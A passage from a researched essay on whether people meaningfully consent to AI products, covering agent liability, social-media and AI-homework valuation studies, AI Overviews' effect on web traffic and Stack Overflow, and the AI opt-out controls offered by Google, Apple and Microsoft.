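Stricter duties would also cost money. If agents caused an average of $30 in losses per user each year and developers had to cover all of it, they would need to charge about $30 more, plus the cost of handling claims. A person who uses her agent only to sort photographs would help cover losses on other people's plane tickets, much as tenants without cars help pay for parking. Developers of free products might remove useful functions instead, or delay new ones. Users already bear the $30 on average, so the duty would mainly spread the loss and give developers a reason to reduce it,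 but people who lose access to a helpful product could still be worse off.

This is a good argument against copying all of car law now, but it doesn't show that developers should owe users nothing until agents become unavoidable. In 1916, when most American families still had no car, New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that a manufacturer could be liable for negligence to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. Cardozo's opinion, which the judges in *Henningsen* quoted at length, was based on the danger of a badly made car, not on anyone's need for one. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agent can empty a bank account could owe its users reasonable care today, while an agent that sorts photographs could remain almost unregulated.

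One factor in *Tunkl* is whether customers could pay extra for protection, which suggests an easier step. Loyal Agents points out that a company building an agent on another developer's model can accept limited duties in its own customer contract, even if the developer accepts none. The company could sell the same agent at two prices, with and without cover for the agent's mistakes. A traveller who declined reasonably priced cover would have made a real decision about the risk, which she does not do now when she clicks through the only terms on offer.

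## Parents, teenagers and the pressure to keep up

What people buy shows only which of the available options they prefer. If companies sold AI agents with and without coverage for mistakes, a traveller's choice would show how much she worried about a wrong ticket, but not whether she was glad that agents existed. Once everyone else uses a product, buyers can't choose a world without it. Economists have begun asking people how much they would value such a world, first for social media and then for AI in schoolwork.

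### What students would pay to switch off TikTok

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which American college students put a value on TikTok and Instagram. The TikTok survey, in July 2023, covered 371 users and 336 non-users. The Instagram survey, that same summer, covered 235 users and 25 non-users.

The researchers first found out how much money each user would want to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They made her a series of offers. If she accepted $100, the next offer was lower, and if she refused, it was higher, until her answers placed her price within a $20 band. She knew that the researchers would pick one student at her university at random and that a computer would draw a payment. If she was picked and the draw exceeded her price, she would leave the platform and receive the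 amount drawn. Otherwise, she would keep her account and get nothing. This gave her a reason to answer honestly, because a student who wanted $50 but held out for $90 would miss a draw of $70.

Next, she named her price again on the understanding that the researchers were also offering to pay the other participating students at her university to leave. Finally, she chose between keeping everyone's accounts active and deactivating them all, including her own. If she chose deactivation, the researchers offered her money to keep the accounts active, and the amount she turned down measured what the shutdown was worth to her.

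| Situation, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| She leaves after the others have also had an offer | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Ninety-two percent of TikTok users wanted to be paid to leave on their own, yet 60 percent would have paid to have everyone leave. Non-users disliked TikTok even more and would have paid an average of $65 for everyone to leave. The result is much weaker for Instagram, where only 46 percent of users would have paid to have everyone leave, and the median user would have wanted to be paid about $10 to agree to it.

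### Why individual willingness to pay misses the trap

A product market trap is a market in which many people use a product that they would prefer did not exist. Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by asking what she would pay for it, or what she would accept to give it up, while other people carry on as before. That works for a toaster, because a person without one is no worse off when her neighbour buys one. It fails when other people's use makes going without the product worse. Two different values are then involved:

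Value of her own account = (using it while others do) − (not using it while others do)

Value of the platform's existence = (using it while others do) − (nobody using it)

The averages for TikTok users imply that the average user was $24 worse off than she would have been if nobody on campus had used it. Her own account was worth $55 to her while others kept theirs, so she would have been $79 worse off ($24 + $55) as the only person to leave. By staying, she avoided $55 of that $79 loss, but an economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefited her.

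Going without TikTok gets worse with every new user, unlike the losing technology in Arthur's model, which doesn't get worse as others adopt its rival. Companies can therefore raise demand by making things worse for non-users, without improving their products. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and that X blocks them from reading full threads.

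The researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed on it, and 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok mainly mentioned a fear of missing out. Addiction is a rival explanation, and a companion study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attributes about a third of social media use to it, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). A student who could not stop scrolling might welcome a shutdown of the whole platform as help with self-control. But closing only her own account would help her too, and only 8 percent of TikTok users would have left on their own without being paid.

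The answers to the second question suggest that a campus pledge to quit might not last. Seventy-two percent of TikTok users still wanted money to leave after the others had received an offer, so many who signed a pledge would be tempted to go back. This may be partly because their friends at other universities would still be on the platform.

The researchers had promised a campus-wide shutdown only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close enough to carry one out. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the second survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 percent, so they had some reason to answer carefully, but less than if they had been sure of it. Many users also declined to take part, and only 39 percent of the Instagram users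 who declined said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. The answers also depended on the wording of the question, since 33 percent of the TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60 percent would have paid to clear it from their campus.

The dollar figures are therefore rough. But the gap between the figures for leaving alone and leaving together is large, and the method does not classify every popular app as a trap. When students valued navigation apps in the same way, they wanted a substantial payment even to give them up together, and only 5 percent preferred a world without such apps.

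### Offering parents an AI subscription

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for the same pattern among parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. ChatGPT requires a parent's consent for users under 18, so these parents, at least officially, decide whether their children use it. The researchers recruited 1,992 parents through Prolific, an online research platform, for two nearly identical experiments in the spring of 2025. The main experiment had 993 participants, all in the United States.

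Each parent stated the largest cash bonus she would give up to get her teenager a three-month premium subscription to Claude, worth $60. She gave four figures, for scenarios in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in her state used AI, and the researchers promised to apply the one closest to the real share. One participant in a hundred would receive the subscription if her figure exceeded a randomly drawn bonus, and the bonus if it didn't. As in the TikTok study, she did best by giving her true valuation.

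They also randomly assigned parents to read one of two messages. Both groups read that advanced AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. One group also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had practised with unrestricted AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. This group also read possible explanations, such as that students stop solving problems for themselves.

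Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for every ten percentage points of additional peer use. The rise from the lowest scenario to the highest was more than 60 percent, or about $11, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026). Combined with an average valuation of just under $23, this rate implies that parents would have paid roughly $17 when a fifth of other teenagers used AI and $28 when four fifths did. Parents would therefore have paid most of the $28 even when few peers used AI. In the highest scenario, the average parent would still have paid less than half the retail price.

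The warning changed what parents believed. Beforehand, both groups thought on average that AI improved students' skills. Afterwards, the parents who had read the warning thought AI harmed those skills, while the others were still optimistic. Yet the two groups' valuations of the subscription differed by only 36 cents, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.747). The data are compatible with the warning having lowered valuations by up to about $2.50, but not by much more.

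The researchers also asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that everyone learn as they did before it. Forty-four percent of the parents who had read only about the benefits said yes, compared with 57 percent of those who had also read the warning. Across both groups, about 500 parents preferred schoolwork without AI, and 458 of them had a teenager who used it.

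### Informed parents who still wanted AI

The parents who read the warning knew more than most people who accept an AI product. They had read about both risks and benefits, and their changed beliefs show that they understood, which largely satisfies the *Belmont Report*'s requirements for information and comprehension. The warning made many of them want a different rule for all students, but it did not make them less willing to pay for their own child's subscription. Better disclosure could not make refusing easier, because the difficulty came from other students' use of AI.

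Most of these parents were probably still acting voluntarily by Colburn's standard, since a teenager slipping a few places in class is a loss that people could reasonably be expected to bear. But a company could not treat their purchases as evidence that they approved of AI in education. The parents are also accepting a risk for someone else, since the teenager would be the one to lose the skill.

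The researchers explain the pattern as a rat race. Suppose a parent thinks AI would do $30 worth of damage to her son's long-term skills, but that without it he would fall behind classmates who use it. She would pay $40 to keep him from falling behind, so she will pay up to $10 for the subscription. Her neighbours reason the same way, so every child ends up with the same rank as before and $30 worth of damage. She would therefore vote for a ban that applied to all of them.

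This explains why an informed parent might still want AI, but not why the warning didn't change her valuation. If she learned that the damage was $35 rather than $30, she should offer $5 instead of $10. The researchers account for this possibility in their formal model by assuming that a person's skills are worth less when everyone else's have declined, so losing them matters less. A simpler explanation is that 94.5 percent of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI and nearly all families had access to free versions, so the subscription would usually have added to existing use. A mother who had just learned about the risk might reasonably have thought that turning down the subscription would do little to protect her daughter.

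The second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, shows that a warning can reduce demand. It left out the sentence about benefits, so one group read only the warning and the other read nothing. The warning lowered the average valuation by $4.22, from about $22.50. It had the most effect where peer pressure was greatest, with a reduction of about $6 when four fifths of peers used AI and only about $2 when a fifth did. The researchers suggest that parents worry less about their children falling behind when nobody has reminded them of the benefits. The two experiments also drew on different countries, which may explain some of the difference in their results. In practice, parents seldom read about a product's risks without also hearing its maker describe the benefits, so the main experiment is closer to the choice they usually face.

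### Did parents respond to pressure or learn about quality?

A parent who hears that 80 percent of teenagers use AI may conclude that it must be good, much as a traveller picks the busier of two restaurants. She would then value AI more because of what she had learned, and her higher valuation would not be a sign of a trap. The researchers ran two more experiments to test this explanation.

In the first experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20 or 80 percent of teenagers used AI and then said whether they would prefer that no student could use it. Support for a ban was about the same in both scenarios. It should have been lower in the 80 percent scenario if high use had persuaded parents that AI was good. But an experiment with so few parents could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

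The other experiment, in October 2025, had 674 participants and used real survey results. Parents were told that either about 40 or about 80 percent of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Those who saw the higher figure rated the quality of Claude's premium plan 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were no more likely to think AI literacy important for their child's future, which counts against another possibility, that wide use had convinced them their children would need AI skills. They also attached slightly more importance to critical thinking, although everyone in this experiment had read the warning that AI might weaken it.

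Learning about quality therefore probably does not explain most of the effect, but this evidence does not rule it out. The information raised parents' estimates of how many teenagers used AI by only 15 points, whereas the scenarios in the main experiment differed by 60. Neither follow-up measured willingness to pay, so the researchers could not check directly whether parents who thought better of the product would pay more for it. Support for a ban is also an imperfect test, because a parent could learn that AI is very good at raising marks and still support a ban.

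Pressure to keep up was common but far from universal among the 458 parents who wanted no AI but whose children used it. When the researchers asked them to explain why, about 20 percent gave reasons to do with keeping up, and one wrote that her family allowed it "so he can keep up with his peers". This was the largest category, and the researchers consider it a minimum, since many people wrote only a sentence or two. Another 26 percent said they limited their child's use or allowed it only outside schoolwork, a compromise that suited them. Eleven percent said they did not control what their child did, so their consent is little more than a formality, whatever the terms of service require.

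### What the experiments leave open

In almost every state in the sample, more than 70 percent of the teenagers already used AI, so only parents' answers for the scenario with 80 percent peer use could affect what anyone won. Parents could not have known this, and they considered each scenario reasonably likely, which gave them a reason to take all four seriously. But they filled in the four figures together, and some may have raised them from one box to the next because they thought the layout implied they should. A study that asked each parent for a price under only one scenario would be more convincing.

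Winners of the subscription prize actually received $60, a link to the sign-up page and instructions for cancelling, because Claude's developer had no way to sell gift subscriptions. Parents who knew this would have had good reason to value the prize at the full $60. The average was much lower, which suggests that most did not know. But because winners received cash, the study measured only what parents said they would give up, not whether they went on to subscribe.

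Participants also had to pass a question about how the draw worked, and only half did. Those who remained were online survey takers, and nearly all of them used AI themselves. A majority of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork in a Pew Research Center survey (Fortune, 2026), so most parents' situations are close to the upper scenarios. But parents with little experience of AI might be more alarmed by the same warning, or less anxious about keeping up.

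Income also affects the answers. A parent with little money to spare may offer $10 for a subscription but worry as much as one who offers $40. Drawing on national surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that better-off parents also encourage their children more to use AI. If they buy the better versions too, the families who feel most left behind may be those whose low offers make their demand look weak.

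What parents want for schools depends on the options they are considering. The ban question gave them only two, and its wording recalled how students used to learn. In a national survey reported in Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6 percent of parents of middle and high school students wanted schools to include material on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent could wish AI had stayed out of schools and still want it taught well now that it is there. A middle course is to use an AI that guides students through problems without giving them the answers. The field experiment behind the warning tested such a version, and it did little or no harm to students' later results. Schools could agree on such a tool, but Campos and Singleton (2026) found in a national survey of principals that policies, teacher training and guidance had lagged behind the spread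 of AI. Until schools catch up, most parents have to decide by themselves.

### Can people leave a chatbot without losing anything?

This may not seem to apply to chatbots. Someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with her friends, but a chatbot does not connect her to anyone, so giving it up should mean losing only its usefulness.

Even without a network, a product can trap people if others' use of it makes life worse for those who go without. Competition for rank can have this effect. If a university has 100 places, a student who writes a better application with AI may take one from a student who does not, even if the two have never met. Luxury goods work in a similar way, because owning a watch changes how people see someone who has none. In a 2023 version of the social media paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also asked American consumers about brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of those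 who had bought such brands for themselves, 44 percent said they would prefer a world without any of them. The survey question had no money at stake, so the answers show that such regrets are common but not how strong they are.

The objection is right about many other uses. A man who asks a chatbot for recipes does not put his neighbours at a disadvantage. For him the chatbot is more like a navigation app, and if he pays for it, he almost certainly gains from it. Schoolwork is unusually competitive, but the pressure to use AI varies with how teachers mark. A pupil loses less by refusing AI when the teacher marks against a fixed standard than when the teacher grades on a curve, which ranks pupils against each other. Even with a fixed standard, the pupil may suffer if the teacher comes to expect the polish of AI-assisted essays. A school could reduce that risk without banning AI for homework,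 by basing more of the grade on work that pupils do in class without it.

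## Web search and question forums: how AI can weaken its alternatives

A pupil who refuses to use AI for her homework can still look things up, but only if other people keep putting good material online. Many of them write for readers who arrive through search engines, and AI products may take those readers away by answering questions with what websites and forums have published. Publishers would then lose income from advertising and subscriptions, and forums would lose the people who ask and answer questions. With less money and fewer contributors, they would publish less and let old pages go out of date. An ordinary search would then turn up less, even for someone who has never used AI.

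Researchers have measured the loss of visits well. The evidence that content has thinned is more mixed, and the harm to people who search without AI is still mostly inferred.

### Fewer clicks

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews by default. These AI-written summaries usually appear above the links on a results page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzes the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. The researchers repeated the participants' 68,879 Google searches a few weeks later to see which ones produced a summary. Participants had clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time.

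Google showed summaries for 53 percent of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8 percent of those with one or two words. If people who type long questions click less anyway, the summaries would look more harmful to websites than they are. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, allowed for the wording of each search and each person's habits, and still found fewer clicks when a summary appeared. They made no causal claim, because they had only observed what people did.

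An experiment has since filled that gap. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans use a desktop Chrome extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the links up. When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Seventy-two percent of these searches ended without such a click when the Overview was shown, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. When a search triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, so the extension probably did not change how people searched. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8 percent.

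About 42 percent of searches triggered an Overview, and people searched equally often in both groups. The figures therefore imply that Overviews reduced total clicks to outside websites by roughly 15 percent. Ad clicks did not change measurably, so Google kept its income from ads while other websites lost visitors.

Google says that the summaries make searching easier and that the clicks websites still get are of higher quality. But visitors in the two groups stayed on websites for similar lengths of time and were equally likely to leave immediately.

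*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides a larger test. It compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, since Google had not yet made Overviews a default in Germany. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the German ones, or some 100 million visits a month. A comparison with French gave almost the same result. The United States supplies only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic, and many searches triggered no Overview, so visits probably fell much more for the searches that did.

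Broader traffic figures are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, but AI did not cause all of that. In the Pew study, people looked elsewhere on Google or left without clicking on a result in about two thirds of searches, with or without an AI summary.

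### From lost visits to lost content

Some publishers have already made cuts. Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and laid off 21 percent of its staff. AI Overviews did not reach the general public until two years into that period, so the figure does not measure their effect alone. The German publisher Bauer only partly blamed AI Overviews when it announced it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, according to PPC Land (2026). Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. When a site like that closes, people who use a search engine without AI lose it too.

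However, fewer visits do not always mean less content. A study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia readership fell most for articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers, but the evidence that people also edited less was weaker. Reddit may even have gained from AI Overviews, the Google search summaries that often cite its discussion forums. Zhang, Cui and Zhang estimated that the summaries increased comments by 12 percent in the Reddit communities they studied, with no detectable change in new posts. Before generative AI, economists also tended to find that news aggregators sent publishers more readers than they took. But aggregators mostly show headlines, while an AI summary may leave readers with no reason to open the article.

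### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The steepest fall has been at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Its users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. These counts cover only new questions, and people may still be reading the archive of about 24 million.

The decline began long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Users posted 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022. In 2025 they posted 108,981, compared with the roughly 800,000 there would have been if the number had kept falling by about 15 percent a year, as it did in 2021 and 2022.

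AI is the obvious explanation for most of that difference, but the site had other problems. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the rules on AI content. Stack Overflow also had a reputation for treating beginners badly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

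Several researchers have tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less, and estimated a fall of 25 percent. Xue and colleagues made comparisons within Stack Overflow and estimated an average decline of 14 percent.

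*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how such estimates can go wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and computer trouble, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect, and found changes as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, seemed to lose 18 percent of their posts after the release, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate.

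This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures of 14 and 25 percent, but it does not account for a 92 percent fall in Stack Overflow's questions between 2022 and 2025. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, a 2024 study, found a marked decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit communities covering overlapping topics. This suggests that AI replaces some kinds of exchange more easily than others. People may go to Reddit partly for company and other people's experiences, whereas programmers usually go to Stack Overflow just to fix a specific problem.

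Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. Basic questions fell from about a third of all questions about the programming language Python before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easy questions declined mainly on subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily, where AI models also had the most material to learn from.

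Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share grows when the total shrinks. If the Python percentages held across the whole site, users posted nearly 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and fewer than 2,000 in December 2025. Some of the missing questions now go to chatbots, and the answers stay in private conversations, where other people with the same problem can't find them as they could on the forum.

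### Did users lose anything?

Most programmers who moved to ChatGPT in 2023 did so while Stack Overflow was still busy, so their choice is fairly good evidence that they preferred ChatGPT. Tangermann, in *Stack Underflow*, quotes the view that people were happy to have a tool that did not call their questions stupid. Losing easy questions on well-covered subjects may do little harm, since the archive already answers many of them.

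A search can succeed without a click. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, use the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the person reads the answer on the results page and leaves satisfied. For example, someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol doesn't need to open a website.

The case for AI Overviews is weaker than the case for chatbots, because Google showed them to people who had come to search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose extension hid the summaries were as satisfied with their searches as other participants and found information just as easily, though the survey may have missed small time savings. More than 95 percent of participants in each group noticed no change in their search pages or were unsure. This makes people's use of Google weak evidence that they accept AI Overviews.

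### Braess's paradox of generative AI

Even if each user chooses well, all of them may end up worse off. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) use a mathematical model to show how this can happen. The paradox in the title is a 1968 result that adding a road to a network can lengthen everyone's trip. The mechanism in their model is closer to the Downs-Thomson paradox, in which bus service gets worse as passengers switch to cars.

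In each round of the model, people take their questions either to a forum or to an AI model that learned from it. The forum becomes less useful as people leave, because fewer remain to answer. The AI goes out of date until its developer trains it again. In the paper's main example, the values to a user are:

Value of the AI = 3 × 0.5ᵏ

Value of the forum = 1 − (share of people using the AI)

Here k is the number of rounds since the last training. The AI is worth 3 when new and loses half its value every round, while the forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it and nothing if nobody does. After the first round, people respond to the values in the previous round, which are A for the AI and F for the forum:

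Share using the AI = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᶠ)

Most people choose the option that was better last time, but some always choose the other. Suppose everyone starts with the AI and the developer never trains it again:

| Round | Share using AI | Value of AI | Value of forum | Average user's total so far | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 4.43 | 2 |
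| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 6.56 | 7 |

The AI makes people better off at first, but from the seventh round on they would have been better off if it had never existed. Part of the later loss comes from the formula, which keeps about a third of people on the AI even after it has become worthless.

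In this example, the developer's most profitable plan is to train the AI in seven of the first 20 rounds, which leaves users better off than the forum alone would. But under other conditions, neglecting the AI can be profitable. Suppose everyone always picks whichever option was better in the previous round. An empty forum is worth nothing to someone who returns alone, so users stay with even a badly outdated AI, and the developer keeps them all without paying for more training. Over 20 rounds, each user gets a total of about 6 (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on), compared with 20 from the forum alone.

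Taitler and Ben-Porat also calculate a *price of anarchy*, which measures how much users lose because the developer pursues its own profit:

Price of anarchy = (users' total under the best training plan) ÷ (users' total under the most profitable plan)

If the developer trained the AI every round, each user would get 3 × 20 = 60, so the price of anarchy is 60 ÷ 6, or 10. Over 200 rounds it is 600 ÷ 6, or 100. It is "unbounded" because it can grow without limit. That result describes the worst cases one can construct and does not estimate harm from any real product. The price of anarchy also compares two ways of running the AI, so a high value does not by itself show that people would be better off without AI.

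The model has only one AI developer, so its users could only switch to the forum. With several competing developers, one that let its product become outdated would lose users to the others. The forum in the model also takes no action, whereas Stack Overflow made a deal in 2024 to supply its material to OpenAI. However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that training restores the AI's full value even when nobody has posted anything new to learn from. If AI needs new answers from people, frequent training will not be enough, even if regulators limit the time between trainings, as Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest they could.

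### Google's missing switch

As of November 2026, Google offered no general setting for turning off AI Overviews, according to *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026). The dispute over Google's AI features intensified in August, when the company said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many schoolchildren who use its classroom software. Within weeks, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year bans on AI use by some or all of their students.

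Google then changed course. In early November it said it would turn off Gemini and Search by default in schools and let administrators switch each on separately. But Search would still include AI Overviews and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot (Rijo, 2026, *Google will cut Search for K-12 students*). Schools that refuse the AI summaries will therefore lose Google Search (Carrillo, 2026, *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*).

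Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion". Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI features would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers. Schools can now choose Search without Gemini, but not Search without the summaries, which many had asked for.

Other people have managed to remove the AI summaries from Google's search results, even though Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". His statement may still be true of how Google ranks results. Agarwal and Sen removed the summaries with a browser extension. Los Angeles has disabled them on school devices, and Fairfax County in Virginia has built its own tool to do so, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026). Los Angeles did not announce the change,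 so parents and students learned of it only when the summaries disappeared. Students did not choose either the introduction of the summaries or their removal.

Adults with their own computers can avoid the summaries by installing an extension or adding "udm=14" to the address of a Google search, which brings up a page of plain web links. They can also switch to another search engine, such as DuckDuckGo, which lets users turn off AI features. Singh (2026) recounts in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* that Google's search engine once suggested DuckDuckGo to someone who wanted to avoid AI. These options are free and take a few minutes, so most adults can avoid AI Overviews. However, Google handles about 90 percent of the world's searches, and most people never look for a way to avoid the summaries.

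Some people do look for an alternative when the change is large enough. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to AI Mode for every search. This group dropped out at a much higher rate than the others, and many of its members installed extensions that restored the plain links. Such an extension lets people avoid the AI, but it does not bring back websites that have closed.

### A web built for agents

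Clémentine Fourrier, an AI researcher, compares the web to a city built around cars in her essay *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?* She argues that people are reshaping the web for AI, which is making slow, independent research harder, just as walking became harder when shops moved away. Some people have told her that websites should become "agentic-first", meaning that owners should prioritize compatibility with AI over human readers.

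Companies have started to build services for AI agents, mostly alongside the pages that people use. Google has opened an interface that lets AI tools read some 40 million technical documents, which it re-indexes every 24 hours. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard for purchases by AI agents, and OpenAI began letting American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Other shops have resisted. That November, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

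Human customers lose nothing when a business adds an interface for AI agents, as long as they can still use the ordinary website. If most orders came through agents, a small shop might eventually neglect its website, but this is a prediction and depends on how many people keep using the site.

Fourrier's comparison works best for showing how one person's choice affects others. Each programmer who takes her questions to a chatbot leaves the forum slightly less useful to those who stay, just as each new driver weakened the case for the streetcar. The comparison is a weaker guide to how hard it is to change course. Copenhagen had to take road space from cars to make room for bicycles, but a search engine can offer both pages with AI and pages without it. A rival can also enter the market without buying land or tearing anything down. Fourrier suggests setting aside parts of the web where AI is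 prohibited, and anyone with a website can try to start one.

Contributors are harder to replace than software. Stack Overflow's licences allow anyone to copy its questions and answers, so a rival could start with most of the archive. But programmers would have little reason to ask new questions there until it had enough experts to answer them.

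## AI built into phones, computers and office software

Someone who dislikes AI in web search can install an extension or change search engines within minutes. She has fewer options when an update adds AI to her computer's operating system, or to the office software that holds ten years of her documents. She chose those products for other reasons, often before they contained any generative AI, and replacing them would usually be more trouble than putting up with the AI features. She can therefore refuse only what the manufacturer lets her switch off. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla have handled this differently.

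### The missing switch in macOS 27

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features on Apple's phones and computers, such as notification summaries and tools that rewrite text. Apple's guide to macOS 15, the first version of its Mac software to include them, describes a single button that turns on the whole set. Users could also turn the whole set off in one place, which deleted the AI models from the device, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*. But AppleInsider's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence* warned in 2025 that Apple turned the features back on with every system update.

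In September 2026 the web developer David Bushell upgraded to macOS 27 and found no switch to turn off Apple Intelligence. He had turned it off in the previous version, but the upgrade turned it back on. *I Said No and Apple Said Yes* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his complaint, which other users shared. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* had already reported that the switch was missing from the first test version of the new iPhone software.

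Bushell was right about the switch. Apple's instructions for macOS 27 list separate controls for Siri, email summaries, suggested replies, voicemail suggestions and several other features. Users must look in System Settings and four apps to find them, and none of the listed controls turns everything off. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether organisations could allow only the AI that runs on the device. An Apple product manager replied that they could not, but that they could manage or turn off individual features.

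He also misidentified a setting, writing that an earlier version had enabled a feature that was "phoning home every 15 minutes with personal data". The setting actually controlled the Apple Intelligence Report, a log that shows users what their Mac has already sent to Apple. Turning the log off does not reduce what Apple receives, and protects only against someone who opens the file on that Mac. Tsai accepted the correction but pointed out that users still had no way to stop the features from sending data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. The mistake shows that disclosure can fail even when a company is trying to inform its users. Apple offered the report to show people what was happening to their data, and an experienced developer mistook it for surveillance.

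For most Mac owners the harm is small, several gigabytes of storage and perhaps ten minutes spent finding the controls. Some will prefer separate controls because they can keep one feature and drop another. But separate controls also narrow what a person can refuse, because people consent to or refuse an act under a particular description of it. Bushell had refused Apple Intelligence as a whole, including anything Apple might add to it later. On macOS 27 he can refuse only the features he knows about, and he must look again after each update. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, now publishes *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) to help people through such settings.

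He could also have kept the old operating system, as some commenters on Tsai's post planned to do. Apple usually provides security updates for the two previous versions of macOS, so this would work for about two years. After that, anyone avoiding the new AI features would also have to go without protection against newly discovered attacks.

### A cheaper plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft offered its customers a way to refuse AI but did not tell most of them about it. Microsoft 365 is a subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 the company added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual price went from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

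A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Microsoft for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically and published a blog post, which together gave them two options, to pay the new price or cancel. But there was also a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. Subscribers were offered this plan only after they had started to cancel, by opening their account settings, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

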